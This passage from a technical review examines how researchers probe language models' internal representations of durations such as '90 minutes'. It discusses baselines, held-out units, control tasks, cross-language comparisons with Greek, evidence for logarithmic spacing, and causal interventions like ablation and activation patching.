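For New York City locations, letter sequences alone scored 0.33, while the published probes on Llama-2 scored 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. Borough names and street numbers could explain the probes' success, so they gave no good evidence of a map of the city. Letter sequences alone scored higher for places around the world (0.61) and in the United States (0.46), but there the probes recovered 63 to 77% of what the letter sequences left unexplained.

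Stated durations are a harder case than either. The words "90" and "minutes" determine the duration completely, so a predictor given the numeral and unit, and trained on every unit, can set the floor at 1. The probe then can't score above the floor, however well the model represents duration. It can do so only when tested on words that its training did not cover.

### Holding out units, wordings and languages

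A researcher can train the probe on durations in seconds, minutes and days, then test it on hours. A predictor that uses only the text has no examples from which to learn the length of an hour, so the baseline score it sets drops sharply. A probe that had only memorised a constant for each unit would also fail. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the equivalent problem for places, where a probe for latitude could add up markers of each place's country. The map would then come from the probe's training rather than from the model.

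A probe needs two scores, one for ranking durations correctly and one for predicting their actual lengths. If it ranks 2, 5 and 20 hours correctly but predicts that they last a few minutes, it has captured the numeral but not the size of the unit. Similarly, when Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from the probes' training data, the probes placed those countries in the right direction on the map but in the wrong absolute position.

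A probe's performance can also depend on how much data the researcher withholds from its training. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one century at a time, Llama-2-7B's error on death years rose only from 0.129 to 0.133, where chance is 0.5. Barenholtz left out a fifth of the people at a time, in consecutive blocks of death years, and R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Leaving out hours while keeping minutes and days resembles Gurnee and Tegmark's easier test, because the missing unit lies between units the probe was trained on. Leaving out everything longer than a day would be closer to Barenholtz's harder test.

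Success on held-out units still does not prove that the model combines numeral and unit. If the model represents the sizes of units in order along one direction, the probe can succeed by adding that direction to the numeral's. Phrases with neither a numeral nor a unit are a stricter test. A probe trained on "90 minutes" and "5,400 seconds" could be tested on "a feature film", "a night's sleep" and "a pregnancy". Success would not show that the probe recovers an exact duration, since films vary in length, but it would be hard to explain by the words in the training phrases.

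If a probe trained on English scores poorly on Greek, that alone does not establish the phrasing account. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on numbers in ordinary notation and in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². Probes trained on one notation scored only 0.56 and 0.34 on the other, but a single probe trained on both scored above 0.998. Training on one notation had therefore missed a direction that worked for both. An English probe might fail on Greek for the same reason.

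Training a probe on both languages has the opposite weakness, because the probe can score perfectly even when the languages share no direction for duration. In the toy model, English durations lie at (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and Greek ones run along a different direction, at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0). If each hidden state also has a third number, 0 for English and 1 for Greek, a single linear probe can add the first two numbers, subtract 2, and subtract 3 times the third number. This recovers 0, 1 and 2 in both languages. Real hidden states contain plenty of information about the language, which joint training can always exploit. Evidence for a shared direction therefore has to come from training on one language and testing on another.

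Digits make even that test too easy, because "90" is the same token in an English and a Greek sentence. Writing the numbers as words avoids this. The Spanish words *minutos* and *segundos* may also share tokens with the English words they resemble, which the Greek alphabet rules out. Training a floor on English text and testing it on the other language would show how much such overlap contributes. When Garg did this for probes of whether a statement is true, the floor scored 0.49 (chance) on statements about Spanish–English translations, and the probes scored 0.97. No results for time across languages yet isolate duration in this way.

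### Random labels and untrained networks

Another way to find out what a probe can achieve by itself is to train it on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, low selectivity means that the probe may have relied on spurious features.

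For durations, the random labels should preserve the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe is using. If that shortcut is the unit word, the researcher can shuffle the real durations among phrases with the same unit, so that "2 hours" might be labelled as 50 hours. Each unit keeps the same average, but the numeral no longer predicts the label. In the set of 24 phrases above, a control probe could still approach 0.91 by recognising units. A real probe that scored 0.95 would then have a selectivity of only about 0.04. The researcher can also give each unit a false size, counting a minute as a day and a day as a second. If the probe learns the false sizes as easily as the true ones, its score reflects its training rather than the model's knowledge of units. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same two controls for a different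 shortcut, the position of a token in a chain of reasoning.

Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best possible solution to a random-label task is to memorise the labels and make a fixed guess for unfamiliar words. The control is therefore bound to fail on a held-out unit, where selectivity adds nothing to the raw score. It is useful for ordinary random splits, but transfer tests need a separate baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that accuracy on random labels dropped when the model's weights were random. The control thus depends on the model as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity between English and Greek could come from how easily the probe distinguishes words in each language.

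Testing a probe on an untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how well it can do from the tokens alone. The untrained network still gives "minutes" and "hours" different hidden states, so a probe can learn a constant for each. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used both kinds of control in six languages. Selectivity for parts of speech was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo, which is poorly represented in the training data of the models they studied. Similarly, a weak result for durations in one language may mean that the model has seen too little of that language, so the probe should work within each language before anyone tests transfer between them.

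Static word vectors are a tougher baseline. Each word gets one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in text, and a phrase gets the average of its words' lists. Barenholtz recovered year of death from such averages with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. With vectors for whole Wikipedia entries instead of separate words, the score was 0.80, almost the same as Llama-2-7B's 0.82 on the same people. This baseline should be unusually strong for durations, because averaging is a form of addition and log duration is the logarithm of the numeral plus that of the unit. If the static vectors for "90" and "minutes" each encode their own magnitude, a probe can recover 90 minutes without any context.

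### Token counts and frequency

"5,400 seconds" and "90 minutes" are the same duration, but the first has more digits and usually more tokens. If longer durations tend to have more tokens in a set of stimuli, a probe can succeed by detecting how much text came before. The researcher can prevent this by balancing token counts across durations, for example by using "9 seconds" and "9 years", which have one digit each. Greek words often take more tokens than English ones, so the counts have to be balanced between languages as well as within each one.

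Frequency is harder to balance, because people write about some durations far more than others. "90 minutes" and "an hour and a half" are both common and often appear in text about films and football, while "5,400 seconds" is rare. The model might represent the first two similarly for that reason alone. Adding "87 minutes" and "5,220 seconds", which both express a less familiar duration, would help separate the effect of duration from that of familiarity.

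Cacioli tested whether word frequency explains the logarithmic spacing of numbers by comparing 26 numerals with 26 nouns to which the model assigned about the same probabilities. If frequency had produced the spacing, the nouns should have shown it too, but their arrangement followed their meanings and was only weakly related to frequency. A study of durations would benefit from a similar set of matched nouns, because the role of frequency there is still open.

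### Comparing distances directly

Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between the hidden states for every pair of phrases and uses a rank correlation to compare these distances with the ones each account predicts, as in the table above. Because it works from distances, it can detect the separate numerals and units that a probe would add together. It also fits no weights, so it avoids the problem of too many dimensions.

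The 171 pairwise distances from Cacioli's 19 durations are not independent, however, because moving one hidden state changes 18 of them. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling which duration belongs to which hidden state thousands of times, recalculating the correlation each time, and counting how often it is at least as high as the real one.

To divide the variance among several explanations, the researcher can fit all of them together:

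distance = *a* + *b*₁ (difference in log duration) + *b*₂ (difference in log numeral) + *b*₃ (different unit word) + *b*₄ (different language)

The differences are absolute values, and the last two terms are 0 or 1. Removing one term and refitting shows how much of the variance only that term explains.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with differences in magnitude and with the number of digits one would have to change to turn one number into the other. Magnitude alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, digits alone 21%, and both together 73%. Magnitude explained 51% that digits could not, digits explained 12% that magnitude could not, and about 10% could belong to either. These results come from ratings rather than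 hidden states, but probes on one Llama model also found magnitude and digits mixed. The distances recovered by a probe for magnitude still had a correlation of 0.39 with differences in digits.

A researcher cannot vary duration, numeral and unit independently, because any two of them determine the third. Stating every duration in every unit removes the correlation between duration and unit, but smaller units then need larger numerals. Pairing every numeral with every unit removes the correlation between numeral and unit, but longer durations still tend to have larger units. Running the experiment with both sets of stimuli would show whether the result depends on the choice between them.

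Comparing languages requires measuring distances between phrases in different languages. In the toy model, the Greek durations are evenly spaced whether or not they share the English direction, so the distances within each language are the same in both cases, but the distances between languages differ. With a shared direction, the English phrase for 100 minutes is closest to the Greek phrase for 100 minutes. With separate directions, it is 5.4 units from that phrase and only 3.6 from the Greek phrase for one minute.

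Distances are also an imperfect measure because they reflect every difference between hidden states, including those unrelated to duration. If language or topic accounts for most of the variation, a small but consistent duration direction may barely affect the correlation, though a probe could find it. A strong case for a shared structure would need both a probe that transfers and hidden states that lie close together when they represent equal durations.

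### Does duration lie nearer to length or to amount?

A model could pass all these tests and still tie duration to length in English and to amount in Greek. Testing this requires three directions in each language: one for duration, one for spatial length and one for amount. The researcher can use phrases such as "40 seconds", "40 metres" and "40 litres", with the same numerals and the same range of logarithms in each set. For each set, with *xᵢ* as the logarithm of the magnitude and *x̄* as the average, the direction is

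*v* = Σᵢ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*) *hᵢ*

This is the direction in which hidden states move, on average, as the magnitude increases. It is more suitable here than the weights of a probe, which also adjust to cancel unrelated features. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The lean towards length in a given language is then

lean = cos(*v*_duration, *v*_length) − cos(*v*_duration, *v*_amount)

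All three directions will be partly similar, because larger numerals appear in each set. Taking the difference removes most of this similarity. The phrasing account predicts a greater lean in English than in Greek or Spanish. In its strongest form, it predicts a positive lean in English and a negative one in Greek. The table uses invented figures to show how the results might look.

| Account | English: cosine with length, amount | Greek: cosine with length, amount | English lean | Greek lean | Difference |
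|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.41 | +0.12 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Shared structure | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.36, 0.35 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
| English-centred | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.29 | +0.12 | +0.11 | 0.01 |

As in the experiments with people, the difference between languages matters more than the association found in either language alone. A model might link duration to length in every language because longer journeys take more time, which would not be evidence that a language's phrasing shapes how the model represents duration.

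The stimuli must not contain "long", "much" or their equivalents, because these words alone could produce the predicted reversal. Suppose a researcher finds the duration direction by subtracting "a short meeting" from "a long meeting", and the length direction by subtracting "a short rope" from "a long rope". Both directions contain the change from "short" to "long". If that change makes up half of each direction's squared length and the rest is unrelated, their cosine is 0.5. The amount direction, from "little water" to "much water", shares nothing with the English duration direction, so their cosine is 0. In Greek, the meeting and the water would share the word for "much", so the two cosines swap. The lean toward length, which is the length cosine minus the amount cosine, is then +0.5 in English and −0.5 in Greek. A model could therefore show a perfect reversal even if its only link between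 duration and space were a word with two senses.

Some ordinary unit words also have other meanings. The Greek for "minute", *lepto*, is also a form of the adjective "thin", and *ora* means both "hour" and the "time" in *poli ora*. English "second" is also an ordinal. The researcher should repeat the analysis, leaving out one unit at a time, to see whether the result depends on any one of them. The surrounding sentences should also be chosen carefully. One of Cacioli's, "The number [N] is a quantity", would be unsuitable here because the word "quantity" refers to an amount.

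Cosines also depend on how the researcher builds the directions. Barenholtz discusses a study of pain in language models in which the direction for pain had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for fear. When the researchers subtracted a neutral baseline instead of a set that included sentences about fear, the cosine rose to 0.58, although the model was the same. Researchers comparing English with Greek therefore have to build every direction the same way in both languages and choose the method before they see the results.

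Noise can also create a false difference between the languages. If the model has seen few Greek texts about distances, its Greek length direction will be poorly estimated, which lowers the cosine with duration. The Greek lean would then drop for reasons unrelated to metaphor. Estimating each direction twice, from separate halves of the phrases, shows how reliable it is and makes it possible to correct for the noise. Running the whole test on weight instead of duration would also help. If the lean for weight differs between English and Greek as much as the lean for duration does, metaphors for time probably don't explain the difference.

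The lean compares directions within a single model, so researchers could calculate it in a model trained on English and another trained on Greek without first aligning their coordinates. Two models would be too few, since English and Greek differ in much besides their metaphors for time. Adding models trained on Swedish and Indonesian, which use length metaphors as English does, and on Spanish, which uses amount metaphors as Greek does, would show whether the lean follows the metaphor or the particular language.

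## How are durations arranged inside current models?

Two studies have measured how language models arrange stated durations, one by Tiblias and colleagues in eight models and one by Cacioli in two others. Both used only English prompts and found roughly logarithmic spacing, in which one day and ten days lie about as far apart as ten days and a hundred. All ten models date from 2024 and have between 2 and 70 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

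### Fitting a shape to the hidden states

Tiblias and colleagues gave the models short problems about three people. In one, Maria, George and Laura start internships on different days in December. The internships last 25 days, 14 days and one week, and the model has to name the person whose internship ends first. The durations came from a list of 38 entries between 1 day and 4 years. The researchers labelled each hidden state with the duration of the correct person's activity and looked for the geometric shape that best fitted the labels.

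Ordinary multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from a mileage chart. The supervised version that Tiblias and colleagues developed starts from a hypothesis about what the distances should be. If durations lie on an evenly marked line, the distance *d* between durations *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* is |*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|. On a logarithmic line, it is |log *yᵢ* − log *yⱼ*|. Other hypotheses arrange the labels in a circle, a semicircle or separate clusters. The method then looks for a matrix *W* that projects the hidden states *xᵢ* into three dimensions and makes this loss as small as possible:

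L = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (‖*W*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)‖² − *d*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*)²)²

Minimising the loss directly is expensive, so the researchers first construct the ideal map and then fit *W* to it by ridge regression. The result is a probe that predicts a point on a map instead of a single number. To measure the fit on held-out sentences, they calculate the stress:

S = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (‖*Wxᵢ* − *Wxⱼ*‖ − *dᵢⱼ*)² / Σᵢ﹤ⱼ *dᵢⱼ*²

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. Suppose the projected hidden states for 1, 10 and 100 days lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The logarithmic hypothesis, in base 10, predicts exactly the distances between them, 1, 1 and 2, so its stress is 0. The linear hypothesis predicts distances of 9, 90 and 99. Rescaling the points to fit these distances as closely as possible puts neighbouring points 49.5 apart and still leaves a stress of 0.18.

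The table gives −log S, so higher scores mean a better fit. The scores are averages over 500 random resamplings of the data.

| Model | Linear | Logarithmic line | Logarithmic semicircle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.63 | 2.71 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 1.99 | 2.72 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 1.87 | 3.27 | 2.39 |
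| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.80 | 2.72 | 2.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 1.79 | 2.82 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 1.63 | 2.62 | 2.09 |

If the reported stress values are natural logarithms, the stress is 0.14 to 0.20 for the linear hypothesis and 0.04 to 0.07 for the logarithmic line. The eighth model, Llama 3.1 70B, required too much computation to resample as often, but a smaller analysis also favoured the logarithmic line. The method does not always favour logarithms, since calendar dates fitted a circle best in most models and twentieth-century events usually fitted a semicircle.

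The models had an orderly internal arrangement of durations even though they could not reliably work out whose activity ended first. Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the duration questions correctly, but the other seven models scored between 9% and 32%, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three names at random.

### Logarithmic spacing or just the right order?

Tiblias and colleagues warn that the logarithmic result may be an artefact, because the durations on their list were themselves spaced logarithmically. The list includes every whole number of days from 1 to 10, but nothing between 3 and 4 years. It contains 28 distinct durations if a month is counted as 30 days. If a model represented only the order of these durations, with equal gaps between neighbours, their ranks from 1 to 28 would correlate at 0.99 with the logarithm of duration, but only at 0.70 with duration itself. The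 model would therefore appear to space durations logarithmically even though it represented nothing about their ratios. Testing evenly spaced durations, such as 10, 20 and 30 days and so on up to 300, would distinguish logarithmic spacing from a representation of order alone.

The list is also short enough that the same phrases appear in both the training and test sentences, so a projection could memorise a position for each. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, and the scores for three of the models fell to about 0.5. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because shuffling gives "one week" a different duration each time it appears, leaving no fixed position to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control would be stricter because each word keeps the same random label. Memorisation explains the gap between the linear and logarithmic scores less convincingly, since a projection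 could memorise either set of positions. However, a few durations of several years dominate the linear score, so small relative errors on those phrases lower it considerably.

Some durations appear on the list in two forms, such as "7 days" and "1 week", or "12 months" and "1 year". Both forms have the same label, so the method is fitted to put them at the same point. The low stress suggests that it mostly does, but both forms were used to fit it. Holding out every phrase with "week" would be a better test.

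Each problem also gives a start date, so the researchers checked whether the hidden states contain both the duration and the start date. They labelled each hidden state with a duration and a day of the year, and fitted a flat map. In Llama 3.2 3B, one axis of the map followed duration and the other followed the start date. Across three models, the scores ranged from 2.2 to 2.6, against about 0.5 with shuffled labels. The duration scale is therefore unlikely to be just tracking the start date.

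The map is not evidence for or against logarithmic spacing, because only the linear hypothesis can handle two labels at once. It also does not show that the model represents duration and date along perpendicular axes. The labels require perpendicular axes in the map, and a linear projection can produce them even if the axes are not perpendicular in the original space.

### From one second to one year

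Cacioli measured distances between hidden states directly, without training a projection that could memorise phrases. For each of the 19 durations, stated in everyday units, Cacioli averaged the hidden states over five sentences. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and criteria before collecting data, and compared three formulas for the distance between durations *s* and *t*:

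- linear: *a* + *b*|*s* − *t*|
- logarithmic: *a* + *b*|log *s* − log *t*|
- power law: *a* + *b*|*s*^β − *t*^β|

The smaller the exponent β, the more the scale compresses long durations. The power law is linear at β = 1 and becomes logarithmic as β approaches 0. At β = 0.1, the step from 10 to 100 seconds is 26% longer than the step from 1 to 10 seconds, whereas the two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale.

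To pass, the logarithmic formula had to beat the linear one both in rank correlation with the measured distances and in a statistical comparison of fit. For durations, it passed in all 16 layers that Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis, roughly the upper half of each network. The result held in both models and with two measures of distance. Cacioli found the same for plain numbers and spatial distances.

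The comparison between the logarithm and the power law was closer, with the power law fitting durations better in 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 of the 16 in Mistral. Cacioli concludes that the models may compress durations somewhat less than a logarithm would. The method cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten similarly, so the result is stronger evidence for compression than for any exact formula.

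The linear formula is easy to beat over such a wide range. A day is only about 0.3% of a year, so it places a second, an hour and a day at almost the same point. The formula will therefore be a poor fit for any model that distinguishes seconds from hours. An arrangement based on the unit words would be a more demanding comparison.

### The unit-boundary check

Cacioli also found that the models represent two different durations in the same unit more similarly than two equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". Cacioli concludes that the arrangement depends on how a duration is expressed and does not abstract across units.

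A model that keeps the numeral and the unit separate can produce both this result and the logarithmic one. The earlier toy model places each phrase by the logarithm of its numeral on one axis and the logarithm of its unit's size on another. For the phrases "1 second", "10 seconds", "1 minute", "10 minutes", "1 hour" and "1 day", the 15 distances between points have a correlation of 0.87 with differences in log duration and 0.58 with differences in duration itself. The logarithmic formula fits much better, even though this model would place "120 seconds" far from "2 minutes".

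Models are likely to arrange durations in a way that looks logarithmic, because everyday phrases use small numbers and the unit carries most of the information about duration. Merely putting seconds, minutes, hours and days in order would already look much like a logarithmic scale.

Cacioli's check counts against a single scale for all phrasings, but the choice of token weakens this evidence. Cacioli usually took the hidden state at the unit word, so "120 seconds" and "5 seconds" could look alike simply because both end in "seconds". Cacioli planned to repeat the analysis with the hidden state at the end of the sentence but did not.

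The preregistered plan also called for rerunning the main analysis with all durations in seconds if similarity across units was low. Cacioli did not run this analysis either, citing both models' chance performance when comparing durations. It would have removed differences in unit words, but the number of digits would have become a confound because it rises roughly with the logarithm of duration. In seconds, a minute has two digits, an hour four and a day five.

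Sasaki and colleagues found a similar dependence on form when models compared lengths and masses. Errors were concentrated in pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the larger number has the smaller unit and the two quantities are nearly equal. Accuracy also varied with how the prompt wrote the unit, for example as "m" or "meter". This spelling should matter little if a model first converts both quantities to a common scale.

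The two studies of durations are compatible because they measured different things. Tiblias and colleagues looked for a few directions in which equal durations lie close together, while Cacioli compared whole hidden states, where much of the distance comes from the words themselves. Neither study tested a projection on units excluded from the projection's training, so it remains open whether the models have a common duration scale in a small subspace.

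### Years and distance from the present

Years show another kind of logarithmic compression, though these results concern dates rather than durations. *The Other Mind* asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 and compared the ratings with three distances: the difference between the years' logarithms, the number of digits that must change to turn one year into the other, and a logarithmic distance measured from 2025.

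On the third scale, 2015 and 2005 are as far apart as 1825 and 1625. The first two are 10 and 20 years from 2025, and the other two are 200 and 400 years from it, so the distance from 2025 doubles within each pair. When two years fall on opposite sides of 2025, the formula adds the logarithms of their distances from 2025 instead of subtracting them.

The distance from 2025 explained the ratings best in six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, where it accounted for 54% of the variance. The ordinary logarithm did best in two models and digit changes in two more. None of the distances explained the ratings from the two smallest Llama models. The researchers fixed the reference year at 2025 in advance. When they estimated it from the ratings instead, the estimates fell between 2010 and 2024 for the five models with a clear result.

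When control prompts called the same numerals "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithm fitted best in most models, which suggests that the word "year" changes how a model treats the numeral. Probes of the hidden states gave partly similar results. In the Qwen models, they recovered the ordinary logarithm most easily in early layers and the distance from 2025 most easily in later ones.

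A year's distance from the present is an elapsed time, so this scale is related to duration. But it doesn't show how a model arranges the durations of a nap, a film and a pregnancy, and a year such as 1969 is associated with events and people in a way that "56 years" is not.

### Could text statistics produce the spacing?

Cacioli explains logarithmic spacing by efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited capacity should use more of it for common values. A code with 100 distinguishable levels for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 carries the most information when each level covers an equal share of the numbers that occur in text. If a number's frequency is proportional to 1/*n*, the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 each account for about a third of those occurrences, so each range gets about a third of the levels and the spacing is logarithmic.

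In general, if frequency is proportional to *n*^−α, the position of *n* on this scale is proportional to

∫₁ⁿ *x*^−α d*x*

which is log *n* when α = 1 and (*n*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) otherwise. With the 0.77 that Cacioli measured in web text, position rises with *n*^0.23, and each tenfold range gets about 1.7 times as many levels as the one before. Cacioli cites theoretical work in which exponents from 0.5 to 1.5 still produce approximately logarithmic compression. But for plain numbers, the fitted exponent β in the models was about 0.01, so they compress large numbers more than this simple calculation predicts. Cacioli suggests that they may have to squeeze numbers into a space that also holds grammar and meaning.

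This argument does not require a model to experience time, or even to understand what a duration is. The evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with a different distribution of numbers. The count also covered whole numbers in general, so a stronger version of the argument would need a count of durations, converted to seconds, in each language of interest.

How often words occur near each other in text could also shape the arrangement. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied static word vectors, which reflect only these frequencies. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and proved that this regularity arranges the months in a circle. Historical years, which do not repeat, form a curved line. Both shapes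 closely matched those in large language models.

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two of them. Many other words vary with the seasons, so "April" and "May" still appear near similar words. Durations could acquire an order in the same way. "Minutes" may occur near "boil" and "bus", and "years" near "war" and "mortgage", without any sentence comparing the two. If the overlap between two durations' contexts depended on their ratio, durations would be spaced logarithmically, but Karkada and colleagues did not study durations.

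Even if models learn the arrangement of durations from text, that would not show whether it follows each language's phrasing or a structure shared across languages. The same learning process that gives durations a common order in English and Greek could also link them to different spatial concepts, because each language's metaphors affect which words occur together.

### Linear, logarithmic and digit-based codes

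Researchers disagree about how models represent plain numbers, and the dispute also applies to durations written with numerals. Some probing studies reviewed by Cacioli concluded that models encode numbers linearly. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can succeed over a short range even if the whole scale is compressed, because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over that range. Marjieh and colleagues also found evidence for compression. When they replaced logarithmic differences with ordinary ones in their model of similarity ratings, the variance explained fell from 73% to 57%, with digit changes included in both cases.

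A probe can succeed without showing how a model arranges durations. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, so its high scores show that the logarithm is recoverable, but not that the model arranges numbers logarithmically rather than linearly.

Alternatively, models may represent a number by its position in several repeating cycles, like the hands of a clock. A cycle of 10 identifies the last digit, and a cycle of 100 the last two. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found such wave patterns throughout the models it examined. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in the input representations of all eight models. Probes based on waves also identified numbers absent from the probes' training data, with over 90% accuracy in most tests.

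In a purely wave-based code, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 510 and 520. On a logarithmic scale, the first pair is about 36 times as far apart as the second. A hidden state could contain both codes, with waves identifying the exact numeral and a compressed scale giving its approximate size. Cacioli's results do not exclude this, because the preregistered plan included a search for waves only if the three distance formulas fitted badly, which they did not.

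A numeral's waves would be the same in "90 seconds" and "90 minutes". This would draw those phrases together and separate "90 minutes" from "5,400 seconds", adding to the unit-boundary effect. Magnitude also matters, at least for plain numbers. Cacioli found that log magnitude uniquely explained 55 to 63% of the variation in distances between them, and digit count 8 to 15%. There is no equivalent breakdown for durations, which would also have to account for the unit word.

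How much the digits matter also depends on context. Digit changes explained 31% of the variance in the ratings when Marjieh and colleagues marked the numerals in the prompt as text strings, but 16% when they marked them as integers. The sentences around a duration may likewise affect how much its digits matter. Štefánik and colleagues found that number probes trained on artificial arithmetic did not work on ordinary prose, while those trained on prose worked on both. Tiblias and colleagues and Cacioli both used artificial sentences, so how models arrange durations in ordinary writing is still untested.

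### Agreement between models is not agreement between languages

Tiblias and colleagues see the agreement between models as a sign that they converge on similar structures, but acknowledge that the models learned mostly from English text. Models from different companies can agree because they learned from similar English pages, just as English speakers from different cities can agree about a metaphor that Greek speakers rarely use. Testing more English-centred models in English would not rule out this explanation.

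Štefánik and colleagues raise the same limitation for numbers. They note that Chinese and Japanese use both Chinese and Arabic numerals and often group large numbers by ten thousands. Whether models centred on those languages develop the same waves is an open question.

Languages can word durations differently even without spatial metaphors. French speakers often call two weeks *quinze jours*, literally "fifteen days". A model that relied on the numeral would place this phrase slightly beyond *deux semaines* ("two weeks"), while one that relied on what speakers mean would place the two together. Either model could still arrange days, weeks and years logarithmically.

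Even if the same spacing appeared in Greek, it would not show whether durations lie nearer to length or to amount. Cacioli found logarithmic compression for both durations and distances from 1 metre to 1,000 kilometres, and amounts such as litres could well show it too.

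## Does the model use the duration information that a probe can read?

A model could arrange durations neatly in its hidden states without using that arrangement to answer questions. Probes and distance measures can't rule this out, because they only show what the hidden states contain. Researchers test what the model uses by changing the hidden states partway through a run and checking whether the answer changes. This test matters for comparing languages, because a probe could find the same scale of duration in English and Greek even if the model worked out its answers differently in each language.

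No published intervention appears to have targeted stated durations such as "90 minutes". Fadnavis and colleagues came closest, using questions about the number of days between two dates. Cacioli intervened on numbers, and Tiblias and colleagues on dates and times of day.

### Ablation, patching and alignment search

Ablation removes chosen directions from a hidden state *x*. If the rows of a matrix *U* are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new hidden state is

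*x*′ = *x* − *U*ᵀ*Ux*

Here *Ux* lists the coordinates of *x* along the chosen directions, and *U*ᵀ turns them back into a vector that can be subtracted. In the earlier toy model, the English phrases for 1, 10 and 100 minutes lie at (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Removing the second direction moves all three to (2, 0), so a later layer that relied on that direction can no longer distinguish the durations.

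Even if ablation doesn't change the answers, the model may still use duration. Suppose each hidden state has a third number that depends on both duration and the topic of the sentence. A probe will mainly use the second number because it is a cleaner measure of duration. If later layers use the third, removing the second will leave the answers unchanged even though they depend on duration.

Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on two questions, copies a hidden state from the source question into the same place in the base question, and lets the model finish. Copying the whole hidden state also transfers everything else about the source question, so researchers often replace only the part that lies in a subspace:

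*x*′ = *x*_base − *U*ᵀ*Ux*_base + *U*ᵀ*Ux*_source

Suppose the base question asks how many days separate 15 March from 22 June (99), and the source question asks about 1 August and 31 August (30). The patched model should answer 30 if the subspace encodes elapsed time, or 169, the number of days from 15 March to 31 August, if it encodes the second date.

Distributed alignment search finds *U* by training. It usually starts from random directions, patches many pairs of questions, and adjusts *U* until the patched answers match those a hypothesis predicts, such as 30 in this example. A subspace scores badly if replacing it disrupts the model's answers without producing the predicted ones.

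Fadnavis and colleagues used the same name for a different search. They ablated instead of patching, and adjusted *U* over 400 training steps to make the correct answer as unlikely as possible. This search finds directions whose removal stops the model from answering correctly, whatever information those directions carry.

### A readable date that the model does not seem to need

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, which correctly answered 42% of the questions about the number of days between two dates. Fadnavis and colleagues trained a probe to predict the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, which puts 31 December next to 1 January. Its R² peaked at 0.996 and was 0.981 at layer 1, the second of the model's 26 layers, where they intervened. Removing the probe's directions at that layer reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. Removing four dimensions found by the search, out of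 2,304, reduced accuracy from 42% to 0 on questions that the search had not used.

Removing the subspaces found by the search had a similar effect in three other models. Accuracy fell from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points or less on average.

The team also tried several other ways of choosing what to remove from Gemma 2 2B.

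| What the researchers removed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.04 |
| The date probe's directions | 0.6 |
| Directions found by repeatedly training a date probe and erasing what it reads | 0 |
| Directions in which a small change most affects the correct answer's probability | 5 |
| 50 features that correlate with the date | 11.5 |
| The four directions in which hidden states vary most | 18.5 |
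| The four dimensions found by the search | 42 |

The paper describes the subspace found by the search as 1,050 times as damaging as a random one. This ratio is the search subspace's loss of 42 points divided by the random subspaces' average loss of 0.04 points. Because the average loss is indistinguishable from zero, the 42-point loss is more meaningful than the ratio.

Fadnavis and colleagues then measured the angle between the probe's directions and the causal subspace, and found that it was about 88 degrees. For two random subspaces with *k* dimensions each in a space of *d* dimensions, the expected angle is close to

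arccos √(*k*/*d*)

With *k* = 4 and *d* = 2,304, this is 87.6 degrees, so the probe's directions were no closer to the causal subspace than random ones.

They explain this by the different goals of the two methods. A probe's best direction for predicting a property *z* is proportional to Σ⁻¹E[*xz*], where Σ describes how the hidden states *x* vary and E[*xz*] describes how they vary together with *z*. The direction whose removal matters most depends instead on how sensitive the model's output is to changes in *x*. The two directions can therefore differ, but it doesn't follow that they must be perpendicular.

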